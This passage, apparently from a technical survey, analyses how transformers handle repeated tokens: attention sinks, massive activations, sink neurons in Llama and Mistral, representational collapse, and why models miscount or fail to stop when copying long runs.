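For repeated tokens, the output is $W_O$ times an average of differently rotated copies of $v$, and how much the copies cancel depends on the attention pattern. For example, a pair of entries might turn by 90 degrees per token. If a head divides its attention equally between the current token and the previous one, the average of the two copies has 71% of the original length and points halfway between them. If it divides its attention equally between the current token and the one two places back, the copies point in opposite directions and average to zero. With ordinary RoPE, the average would be $v$ for both patterns.

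If the attention pattern depends only on distance and fades within, say, 50 tokens, the outputs still nearly stop changing after about 50 copies, because each later position averages the same rotations with the same weights. So a RoVE head can easily distinguish the third copy from the thirtieth but may not be able to distinguish the 300th from the 3,000th.

In models with 354 million parameters, García-Castellanos and colleagues found that rotating the values slightly improved predictions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 15.64 to 15.52 on sequences of the length used in training.

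*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same operation in a large language model, but for a different reason. The model saves memory by using one vector as both key and value, so rotating the keys also rotates the values. This would make the outputs carry absolute positions. The model therefore rotates the last 64 entries of each head's output back by the current position, so that they carry only relative distances.

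### A prefix before the copies

Most prompts start with something other than the repeated token, such as a BOS token or an instruction. The values are then not all equal, so the outputs at the copies differ, but the difference shrinks as the repetition gets longer.

Suppose that BOS has an exponentiated score of 50 with the current query and each of the $n$ copies has 1. BOS gets a weight of

$$w_n = \frac{50}{50 + n}$$

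and the head's output is

$$o = W_O \big( w_n v_{\text{BOS}} + (1 - w_n) \, v \big)$$

| Copies | Weight on BOS | Weight on all copies together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After 10 copies, the output is mostly the value of BOS, and after 5,000 it is almost entirely the value of the repeated token, even though no score has changed. The number of copies needed to bring the weight of BOS down to a half grows exponentially with its score. If its score is 10 points higher than each copy's before the exponential, this takes about 22,000 copies.

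Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They show that when a text consists of $k$ fixed prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of another token, the model's representation of the last copy converges, as $n$ grows, to its representation of that token in a text by itself. The theorem assumes that position acts only on queries and keys, and that its effect on the attention scores is bounded. RoPE's effect is bounded because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

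For one layer, the proof needs little more than the softmax formula. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than some constant $\delta$, no token can get a weight above $e^\delta / n$. Only the prefix tokens have values different from $v$, so the distance between the last copy's output and $W_O v$ is

$$\Big\| W_O \sum_{j \le k} a_j (v_j - v) \Big\| \le \| W_O \| \, \frac{2 r k \, e^\delta}{n}$$

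where $r$ is the length of the longest value. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. The MLP can enlarge the remaining difference only by a constant factor, so the layer's final output converges as well.

For more layers, Yona and colleagues argue by induction, but their written step tracks only the last copy. The second layer also draws on earlier copies, and the first few of them, which come right after the prefix, may still be far from the limit. An averaging argument closes the gap. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the distance between the $m$-th copy and the limit after the first layer. Each copy gets a weight of at most $e^\delta / n$ in the second layer, so all the copies together contribute an error of at most a constant times

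$$\frac{e^\delta}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \epsilon_m$$

Since $\epsilon_m$ goes to zero, so does its average, and the early copies contribute less and less to that average. The same argument applies to each later layer, but convergence can be slower. If $\epsilon_m$ shrinks like $1/m$, the average shrinks like $(\log n)/n$, and each additional layer can add another factor of $\log n$.

ALiBi does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its penalty grows without bound. The conclusion still holds, since the prefix's attention weight falls exponentially with distance and almost all the attention goes to recent copies, which are already close to the limit. A head with a slope of 1/2 gives the prefix almost no weight after a few dozen tokens, but a head with a slope of 1/256 may take thousands.

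Yona and colleagues also checked the first attention layer of LLaMA-2. They placed BOS and a short prefix before 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", and compared the layer's output at the copies with its output for the same word alone, without BOS. The two outputs became visibly closer within the 500 repetitions. By the example above, this suggests that BOS and the prefix do not score overwhelmingly higher than the repeated word in the heads that contribute most to the output.

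A prefix also limits what one can infer from repeated tokens alone. Fu and colleagues conclude from their tests that RoPE and ALiBi shape the attention weights but leave no lasting information about position in the running vectors. This is true for a text of identical tokens, but with a single BOS token in front, the output changes between the 10th copy and the 500th, so the running vectors differ by position. This happens even in a model without position encoding, because adding copies reduces the share of attention that BOS receives.

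### When the weights do not sum to 1

The proof's other premise is that the weights sum to 1, and some recent models drop it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned number to each head's softmax denominator. With $z$ for this number, the weight becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}} + e^{z}}$$

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this lets the total attention of a head differ from 1 and even come close to 0. The extra term acts like a BOS token whose value is zero. If $e^z$ is 50 and each copy has an exponentiated score of 1, the copies together get $n/(50+n)$, and the output is

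$$o = \frac{n}{50 + n} \, W_O v$$

The output points in the same direction at every copy, but its length grows from 2% of the length of $W_O v$ at the first copy to 17% at the tenth and 91% at the 500th. The model adds this output to the token embedding, which is the same at every copy, so the running vectors now differ in direction too.

Fu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS, unlike Llama 2 and BLOOM, keeps its sink when all tokens are identical. They attribute this to slight differences that the learned term creates between the attention weights of identical tokens. In the first layer, however, the term cannot favour one copy over another, because it is part of the denominator shared by all the weights from a position. It does change the total of those weights, so later layers receive different running vectors.

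Their own proposal, Elastic-Softmax, makes the output depend on the pattern more directly. It shifts each softmax weight by $\tau / i$, where $\tau$ is a learned number that starts at −1, and sets negative results to zero. At the starting value, the weights that remain add up to

$$\sum_{j \le i} \max\Big( a_{ij} - \frac{1}{i}, \; 0 \Big)$$

which is the total variation distance between the pattern and a uniform one. A head that spreads its attention evenly over identical tokens therefore has an output of zero, and a head that concentrates on a few of them passes on a large part of $v$.

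Linear attention has no softmax. In the small test models of Rizwan and colleagues, a linear layer adds each new key and value to a memory that decays a little at every token. If the memory keeps 90% of its content per step, the output for a repeated token is proportional to 1 at the first copy, 1.9 at the second and 2.71 at the third, and it levels off near 10. The difference between successive outputs therefore shrinks until it is hardly noticeable. A layer that rescales its output to a fixed length would remove these differences.

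An output gate is a different matter. Rizwan and colleagues describe a design by Qiu and co-workers in which each head multiplies its output by factors between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its input. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. If the gate $g$ depends only on the running vector at the current position, identical tokens have identical gates, and the output is

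$$o_i = W_O (g \odot v)$$

at every copy. So a gate and a learned term in the denominator can both bring a head's output close to zero, but only the learned term makes repeated tokens distinguishable.

### Repeated phrases

In "A B C A B C", where each letter stands for one token, the values the head can attend to are not all equal, so the proof doesn't apply. The affinity between two tokens is the same wherever they recur, so if the head ignores position, the second "A" has the same score with "B" as any other "A" would. But the softmax divides by a different sum at each position, so the weights change.

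Suppose that for the query "A", the exponentiated scores are 2 for "A", 1 for "B" and 1 for "C". The first "A" can attend only to itself. At the second "A", the two copies of "A" together get 4/6 of the attention, and at the third, the three copies get 6/10. With more repetitions the share approaches 0.5, the value it would have if every token in the phrase had occurred equally often. The output over a long repetition of a phrase thus also approaches a limit, but each token in the phrase has its own.

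At the end of every complete phrase, including the first, the output of a head without position encoding equals its limit. The second "C" sees two copies of each token where the first "C" saw one, which doubles both the numerators and the denominator and leaves the output unchanged. ALiBi gives the same result, since moving back by one phrase multiplies all three exponentiated scores by the same factor. RoPE generally does not, because each token pair's score oscillates with distance in its own way, so the extra distance changes the scores by different amounts. Even without position encoding, the equality does not extend to the next layer, because the second "A" and "B" have different first-layer outputs from the first "A" and "B" and so give the second "C" different keys and values.

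Without position encoding, only the causal mask separates the two copies of "A", because it lets the second copy attend to more tokens than the first. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) proves that in image models, which have no such mask, two identical patches with equal position vectors get identical attention outputs, whatever the rest of the image contains.

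A head can use the repetition to attend from the second "A" to the first, as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 do. But to continue the phrase, the model needs the token that followed the first "A", and a first-layer head without position encoding can't identify it. At the last token of "A B C A" and of "A C B A", the head attends over the same four tokens and so gives the same output, although the right continuation is "B" in the first text and "C" in the second.

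Position helps only if the length of the phrase is known in advance. A head that always attends two places back would pick the right token in both examples, but in "A B C D A" it would attend to "C" instead of "B", which is three places back. Only an induction head can find the right token at any distance. In these models, induction heads can work only from the second layer on, after the first layer has added information about the preceding token to each running vector.

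## How repeated tokens come to look like the start of a text

In ordinary text, only the first token is sure to have an attention output made from a single value vector, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Several RoPE models use this unmixed value to identify the start of a text. In a run of one repeated token, every position has this same unmixed value, so later layers process each copy as if it were the first token.

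### An unmixed value as a mark

At the first token, the attention output of the whole layer is

$$o_1 = \Big( \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h \Big) \, n_1$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the matrix in brackets is the same for every text. A later token's output is a blend of many values, and the blend changes with the context.

Blending usually makes the output shorter. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* models the values as vectors of length 1 that all have the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ with a common direction and are otherwise unrelated. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

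$$\mathbb{E} \Big\| \sum_j a_{ij} v_j \Big\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2) \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

For the first token, the sum on the right is 1, so the length is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a head spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the length is about 0.51. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the measured length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th. But the second token's output is nearly as long as the first's (0.82 against 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.03 against 1.04 in Llama-3.2-1B), so length alone would be a poor way to identify the first token, and the direction of the output must carry much of the information.

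The formula assumes that the values at different positions are unrelated, which is false when all the tokens are the same. The blend is then $v$ itself, with the same length and direction as at the first position.

The mark appears in an earlier layer than the sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters through ten stages of training and found no first-token sinks in the first two layers at any stage. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* gives the share of heads with a first-position sink in Llama models, averaged over all layers and again without the earliest ones. These averages imply that, with a BOS token, the share in the first layer is about 37% in Llama-3.1-8B, 64% in Llama-3.2-1B and 78% in Llama-3.2-3B. Without a BOS token, the share is zero in the first two layers of all three models. From the third layer on, sinks are almost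 as common without BOS as with it.

In these models, a first-layer sink depends on the embedding of one particular token, whereas sinks in later layers can form with any first token.

### From the mark to a massive activation

Between the mark and the sink, an MLP in one of the early layers turns the mark into a massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, this is the second layer's MLP. Like the MLPs in most recent models, it multiplies two linear functions of its input together. Sun and colleagues show that, for the few entries of the running vector that become extreme, the result is approximately

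$$\lambda \, (s \cdot n)^2$$

where $n$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. An input with ten times the component along $s$ produces an output a hundred times as large. The extreme entries share nearly the same $s$, so they all become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens acquired massive activations there, though they rarely do so at other positions. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. When a text begins with a run of one repeated token, each copy matches a lone token at the first position, so nearly any token in these models produces a massive activation at every position of such a run.

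Full stops and newlines can acquire massive activations in the middle of a text. According to Sun and colleagues, this happens because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many early heads, whatever comes before them, so the heads' outputs at these positions include little from earlier tokens.

### Sink neurons in Llama and Mistral

Yona and colleagues describe how the first layer of Llama 2 distinguishes the first token from later ones. In the layer's heads, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so its score with itself is close to zero and other tokens can easily outscore it. Suppose a token's exponentiated score is 1 with itself and 10 with any other token. The last of six different tokens then puts only 1/51 of its attention on itself. The first token puts all of its attention on itself, because no tokens come before it.

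Such a head responds when no different tokens are in view, whether at the first position or in a run of identical tokens. Yona and colleagues also found a single neuron in the first layer's MLP (number 912, counting from 0) that perfectly separates first tokens from later ones in their data.

To find the neurons behind the massive activations, they ranked MLP neurons by how much each adds to the running vector at BOS. They set the top candidates to zero and kept those whose zeroing shortened the vectors. Zeroing these sink neurons had the same effect at BOS and at the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that one mechanism produces the massive activations in both places. The table gives the number of repetitions they needed, with layers counted from 1.

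| Model | Repetitions | Layer of the sink neurons | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are large because the copies first have to outweigh the BOS token in front of them. The heads that make the mark distinct also raise the number of copies needed, since they attend more to BOS than to another copy of the current token. Differences between models in the table may come from fairly small differences in attention scores. If the copies must reach the same share of attention in each model, a model that needs nine times as many copies as another differs from it by only 2.2 in the score before the exponential.

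Some tokens in Llama 2 never triggered the effect in Yona and colleagues' tests, and at least three of these are ordinary words or pieces of words. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that 99.65% of Llama 2's vocabulary produces a massive activation in first position. The prefix may explain the difference. By the convergence theorem, the copies approach the state of a lone token, but some tokens may need more copies to do so than Yona and colleagues tried.

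They found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2. Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral have sink neurons that respond to both BOS and long repetition, but how their first layers produce the mark remains unexplained. Researchers have used long repetition to extract memorised training data from language models, but it is also unclear how the sinks contribute to this.

#### A patch and its cost

Yona and colleagues tested the mechanism further by trying to repair it. Their patch takes a sink neuron's value at the second token, where the neuron is normally inactive, and copies it to every later position. BOS keeps its massive activation, but later tokens can no longer acquire one through that neuron. They show with sample outputs that this stops the model from drifting into unrelated text, but do not give a success rate. They also ran three of the models on five standard benchmarks before and after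 the patch. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, but Mistral scored slightly lower on all five benchmarks, which suggests a small but real loss in performance. The patch acts on every token after the first, so it may also block massive activations that are useful in ordinary text, such as those at full stops.

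### Creating the mark in the middle of a text

The work on sink neurons traces the massive activations back to their source. Kiya and colleagues instead created an unmixed value and observed whether a sink followed.

One experiment separated the effect of BOS from that of the first position by swapping BOS with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads then had an attention sink at BOS in its new place, and 92% still had one at the first position, now occupied by an ordinary token. The figures were 43% and 89% in Llama-3.2-3B, but 64% and only 17% in Mistral-7B. Evidently, a model can form a sink in two independent ways, through the embedding of BOS and through the first position.

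To study the second route alone, they removed BOS and made two changes, each on 100 passages of 64 tokens. One change rotated the first token's key as if the token stood at a random later position. The other forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the altered token.

| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key rotation changed | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, forced to attend to itself |
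|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing the rotation had little effect except in Mistral, where sinks became more common. Forcing self-attention created sinks and massive activations in all five models.

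The early layers account for nearly all of this. When Kiya and colleagues forced self-attention in only the first three layers, the share of heads with a sink was 90–93% of the share when they forced it in all layers. Forcing it in the middle or late layers had no effect.

The first layer alone was enough in Pythia (44.4%) and Mistral (13.9%), but it gave only 13.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and 2.4% in Llama-2-7B. The Llama 2 result qualifies the claim that the first attention layer marks the first token. Llama 2's sink neurons are in the second layer's MLP, so the second layer's attention runs before them and can apparently remove the mark by mixing in values from different tokens. A real first token has unmixed values in both layers, as does a token in a uniform run.

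#### One different token in a run

Forcing a token to attend to itself changes both where its attention goes and whether its output blends different tokens. Repeating one token separates these effects, because the output stays unmixed even when the attention is spread out. Kiya and colleagues built runs of 64 identical tokens without BOS, and versions with one different token in first, second or third place. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the first position.

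| Model | All identical | Different token first | Different token second | Different token third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position when the input was one token repeated throughout. When the third token was different, they appeared at the two copies before it and subsided afterwards. Those two copies then share the attention that a single sink would get. This sharing is visible in Llama-2-7B under a stricter threshold. The proportion of heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.5 is 65% when the different token is second and 8% when it is third.

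It is less obvious why the later copies lose the mark. If the last token spread its attention evenly, 63 of the 64 values averaged into its output would still be identical. Either some heads give the different token far more than 1/64 of their attention, as Llama 2's preference for other tokens would imply, or the MLPs respond to very slight mixing.

#### Mistral and Pythia

The results for Mistral and Pythia are weaker, probably for different reasons. Mistral relies on BOS, which Kiya and colleagues left out of these tests. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that removing BOS from Mistral-7B cuts the share of heads with a first-position sink from 87% to 2%. The paper suggests that training with sliding-window attention, which reaches back only a fixed number of tokens, kept the model from learning to use the first position itself, but it does not test this by training a model with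 and without the sliding window.

Pythia has no BOS, and forced self-attention works well in it. In the runs where a different token comes first, the share of Pythia's heads with a sink falls from 62% with 16 tokens to 9% with 32 and 0.6% with 64. This may be because Pythia's heads give the different token little extra attention, which would leave the later copies nearly unmixed and let them take attention away from the first token. Kiya and colleagues observed that the repeated tokens in Pythia get more attention than the different one, which fits this explanation, but they leave the cause open.

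Part of the drop also comes from using a fixed threshold for texts of different lengths. With even attention, the first token gets an average weight of 0.21 in a text of 16 tokens and 0.07 in a text of 64. At a threshold of 0.2, most heads should therefore count as having a sink in a uniform run of 16 tokens, and most do in all five models.

### RoPE's part in the failure

Yona and colleagues say that RoPE makes it hard for a model to tell the first token from repeated ones. Kiya and colleagues emphasize the opposite in their title, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. The two claims are compatible. Repeated tokens have identical values because RoPE doesn't rotate values, but the sink comes from how the model uses an unmixed value, and that doesn't require rotation.

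The experiment with the first key is weaker evidence than the one with forced self-attention. Rotating the first key changes how much attention later tokens give to the first token, but that token's weight on itself stays at 1, so its output and its mark don't change. The experiment also changes only keys, so, as Kiya and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot rule out a contribution from the rotation of queries. Under forced self-attention, the 16th token becomes a sink even though it keeps the rotations of the 16th position, so a sink does not require the rotations of the first position.

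All five of these models use RoPE, so they can't show what happens without it. Fu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, and BLOOM uses ALiBi instead. The table compares the lengths of the vectors in an ordinary text with those in a text that repeats one word.

| Vector | First token, ordinary text | Later tokens, ordinary text | Every position, repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B query | 1.46 | 6.07–8.20 | 1.46 |
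| Qwen3-4B key | 3.07 | 4.37–5.78 | 3.05–3.07 |
| Qwen3-4B value | 0.46 | 2.61–4.75 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM query | 6.12 | 7.48–9.26 | 6.10 |
| BLOOM key | 13.00 | 13.55–15.74 | 12.98 |
| BLOOM value | 0.15 | 4.97–8.75 | 0.13 |

The identical-output proof implies that the vectors in the last column are the same at every position. In both models, these vectors also resemble those in the first column, which come from the first token of an ordinary text that starts with a different word. This holds even though BLOOM does not use rotary position embeddings. The proof does not imply this resemblance, so it is the best sign in these data that the model treats each copy of the repeated token as the start of a text.

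Because its value vector is very short, attending to such a token also adds little to the running vector. In ordinary text only the sink has a value this short, so a head can add almost nothing by attending to the sink. In a run of one repeated token, every value the head can attend to is that short, so the head adds little wherever it attends.

### Many massive activations, little attention each

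In Kiya and colleagues' uniform runs, every position of Llama-3.2-3B has massive activations, yet no head has a sink at the first position. The softmax explains how both can be true. Suppose that $m$ positions have the mark and an exponentiated score of $S$ with the current query, while $r$ other positions have a score of 1. Each marked position gets a weight of

$$\frac{S}{mS + r}$$

If $S$ is 1,000, a single marked token among 63 unmarked ones gets 94% of the attention. If all 64 tokens are marked, each gets 1.6%. A massive activation can raise a token's score, but the token becomes a sink only if its score is well above those of the other tokens visible to the query.

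The copies in a uniform run have equal keys before any rotation, so they receive similar attention scores. When a BOS token precedes a long run, it also competes with the copies for attention. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation almost erases the differences between tokens with massive activations. A few extreme entries dominate the running vector in nearly fixed proportions, so the normalised vectors have cosine similarities close to 1. A head that gives BOS a high score will then give a similar score to every copy that has developed massive activations.

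Yona and colleagues report that, in the middle layers of Llama 2, repeated tokens get about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. With hundreds of copies, this can be true of the copies' attention scores or their combined weight, but not of each copy's weight, because attention weights sum to 1.

Sinks can also exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that normalise the output of each attention and MLP block as well as its input. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. A third design replaces normalisation with a function applied to each entry separately. Its largest activation was 153, and the share of heads with a sink rose to 61.0%.

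### How GPT-2 marks the start

GPT-2 has a more direct mark, because it adds a learned vector to the embedding at the first position. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the sink to one part of the attention score in the later layers:

$$b_Q \cdot W_K n_j$$

Here $b_Q$ is the query bias and $n_j$ is the normalised running vector at the attended position. This part is the same for every query, so a high value at the first position makes all later tokens attend more to that position.

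The value is high because of what the first layer's MLP does to the position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues define a processed position vector,

$$\hat p_j = p_j + \mathrm{MLP}_1(p_j)$$

Three of the 768 entries in the vector at the first position are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The query bias and key weights in later layers are largest at the same three entries, and this combination produces the high attention score.

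They tested each part on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, all cut to 40 tokens. The table shows the average attention weight in layers 4 to 11 from tokens in the second half of a passage to its first token.

| Change | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Processed vectors for positions 1 and 2 swapped in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
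| Unprocessed vectors swapped in the same place | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three extreme entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |

In GPT-2, replacing the first position vector almost eliminates the sink, even though the first token still attends only to itself, so a value unmixed with those of other tokens is not enough to produce a sink. In a run of identical tokens, only the first copy is marked as the start of the text, because only it receives the first position vector. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL keeps most of its sinks when the input is a repeated token, and with a similar attention plot for GPT-2 by Fu and colleagues.

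The circuit is specific to GPT-2's design. Llama models have neither a query bias nor learned position vectors and still form strong sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can build a sink from whatever components a model has. They acknowledge that even in GPT-2 the three parts do not fully explain the sink, because a weaker one remains after some of the changes. With all position vectors removed, the first token still receives a weight of 0.099, about three times the 0.034 it would get under uniform attention. The causal mask could be the reason, but GPT-2 was never trained without position vectors, so its behaviour without them is weak evidence about how it normally works.

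## Whether a model can tell how long a repetition is

If a text consists only of copies of one token, a RoPE or ALiBi model has the same state at every position, so none of its states depends on the number of copies. Most prompts also contain a BOS token, an instruction or both, and in those the number of copies does affect the model's states, but each additional copy changes them less.

### What the other tokens add

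In the earlier example, where BOS has an exponentiated score of 50 and each of $n$ copies has 1, BOS gets a weight of $50/(50+n)$. One more copy lowers this weight by

$$\frac{50}{(50+n)(51+n)}$$

| Copies | Drop in the weight on BOS from one more copy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.00016 |
| 5,000 | 0.000002 |

In exact arithmetic, each length produces a different attention weight, so the model could in principle recover the length from that weight. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) builds a counter this way by setting a head's query and key matrices to zero. All scores are then equal, and the weight on the start marker is one divided by the number of tokens so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists the same method among its standard constructions.

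Trained models can learn something similar. *Contextual Counting* (2024) examines a small model without position encoding, trained to count the 1s in one region of a sequence. The head that produces the answer attends only to BOS and to the 1s in that region, so its output is a mixture of their two values that depends on the count. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that models with RoPE or no position encoding failed badly at some counting tasks, even at the lengths used in training, and that adding a BOS token fixed this. The token helped less on longer sequences, which is consistent with a signal that weakens as length grows.

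Rounding limits which repetition lengths this signal can distinguish. Many models store their vectors in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. With the scores above, some neighbouring lengths start to round to the same BOS weight at about 110 copies. This would happen at other lengths in heads with other scores, so 110 is only a rough guide.

### Representations that become arbitrarily close

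The general question goes back to *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which compares a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that as the text grows, the last token's final representations in the two versions become arbitrarily close, an effect it calls representational collapse. The theorem requires only the last token to repeat, so it also covers texts whose other tokens vary. Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model gives the same answer to both texts and must miscount at least one of them.

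The theorem assumes that the effect of position fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues took this condition from claims about RoPE in *RoFormer*, but they acknowledge that those claims don't always hold, so the theorem doesn't prove convergence for RoPE. They did see the same convergence in experiments on a single untrained attention layer with four position schemes, including RoPE.

They also measured the effect in Google's Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in a run and compared its last-layer representations for runs that differed in length by one digit. At about 50 digits, the difference was near the limit of the machine's precision. With random digits, it shrank more slowly. When the task was to copy a run of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

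A model can also fail to identify a distinct token at the end of a run. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" when the string was about 300 digits long. It did much better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit.

### Copying a run and stopping

Copying tests run length more directly, because the model has to stop after the right number of tokens. On random text, an induction head can locate its position in the source by matching the last few copied letters, but in a run of one letter every position matches, so matching doesn't show how much has been copied.

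*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on copying strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The strings were random, repetitive (made of blocks averaging 101 identical letters) or a single letter repeated, with 50 trials for each length and type. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but accuracy fell on the other two types, sometimes drastically. Some answers ran far too long and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 43 of 250 trials with repetitive strings and 69 of 250 with single-letter strings, but never with random ones.

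When asked to copy 300 b's in one trial, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. At four letters per token, that is about the 20,000-token limit, so the model probably never stopped by itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LoopGuard* why such a loop can sustain itself under RoPE. Position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so once the recent states repeat, each step has nearly the same scores and attention output as the corresponding step one cycle earlier.

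The tokenizer complicates the test because the last token can reveal part of the length. In one of OpenAI's tokenizers, 300 b's become 75 copies of a four-letter token, and 302 b's become the same 75 copies followed by "bb". The rest of the length depends on how many four-letter tokens there are.

Repetition also makes copying harder when the repeated unit contains different tokens. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, repeated blocks of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some tokens at random. In all three models they tested, exact copies became rarer as more blocks stayed intact. They suspect the models find their place by matching the local context, which fails when many places look alike. Identical values can't be the whole explanation, since the tokens within a block differ.

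### How rounding can erase the length

Guo and colleagues prove that some models must fail on long runs, regardless of their width. The proof covers models in which position only adds a bias to each attention score, and that bias stops changing beyond some distance. These include models without position encoding and some with hard attention windows. ALiBi is included only if the program computes the penalty by adding the slope once per step and rounding each time, because the rounded penalty then eventually stops growing.

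The argument relies on the fact that if a program keeps adding the same number, rounding eventually stops the sum from changing. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a program that keeps adding 1 never gets past 256. A format with $p$ bits has at most $2^p$ different numbers, so the sum must stop changing within $2^p$ steps, provided it doesn't overflow.

Softmax attention needs two sums, one of the exponentiated scores and one of the values multiplied by them. Suppose the program adds up both from left to right. For a token late in a long run, the terms fall into three blocks:

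1. The prefix and the earliest copies contribute the same terms however long the run is.
2. The copies in the middle all have the same state and the same bias, so each adds the same amount.
3. The nearest copies may have different biases, but these depend only on distance and are the same for every late token.

A longer run adds terms only to the middle block. If that block already has $2^p$ copies, both sums have stopped changing by its end, and further copies make no difference to the head's output. The late copies therefore leave the layer with identical states, and the argument repeats in the next layer. For a model with $D$ layers, the next-token scores stop depending on the run's length after

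$$\kappa_D = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D} \left( \bar n_\ell + 2^p \right)$$

copies, where $\bar n_\ell$ is the distance beyond which all biases in layer $\ell$ are constant.

As a result, the model cannot stop correctly on long enough runs. If it outputs the last "b" of the copy correctly, its next-token scores are exactly the same one step later, when it should stop, so it outputs another "b" and continues until the context is full.

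At ordinary 16-bit precision with 32 layers, the guaranteed threshold is about 2.1 million tokens, even without any position bias. Sums can stop growing much earlier, as they do at 256 in the example, but attention programs commonly keep them in 32-bit numbers, where a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops growing only at about 16.8 million. The lemma therefore can't account for failures at 300 letters.

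Guo and colleagues note that with exact sums, the share of attention on the run relative to the prefix can keep carrying information about length. Their lemma doesn't cover RoPE, sinusoidal position vectors or ALiBi in its usual form, so they report only observed failures for these. It is not known whether the argument extends to other ways of adding up the terms.

### Writing distance into the values

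A rotation of the values can provide a signal that does not fade. RoVE rotates values in addition to queries and keys, but the model that Guo and colleagues trained rotates only values and outputs. If a head puts all its attention on a marker at position $a$, its rotated output at position $t$ is

$$R^t R^{-a} v = R^{t-a} v$$

The vector keeps its full length at any distance and rotates by the same angle with each token. The fixed marker is essential because a head that attends only to the last few copies would average the same rotations at every late position.

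One rotation with a short period can't identify a long distance, because its angles repeat. The model therefore uses four heads with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens. Each head gives the remainder when the distance is divided by its period. A distance of 300 has the remainders 0, 6, 3 and 1, and a distance of 301 has 1, 0, 4 and 2. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders.

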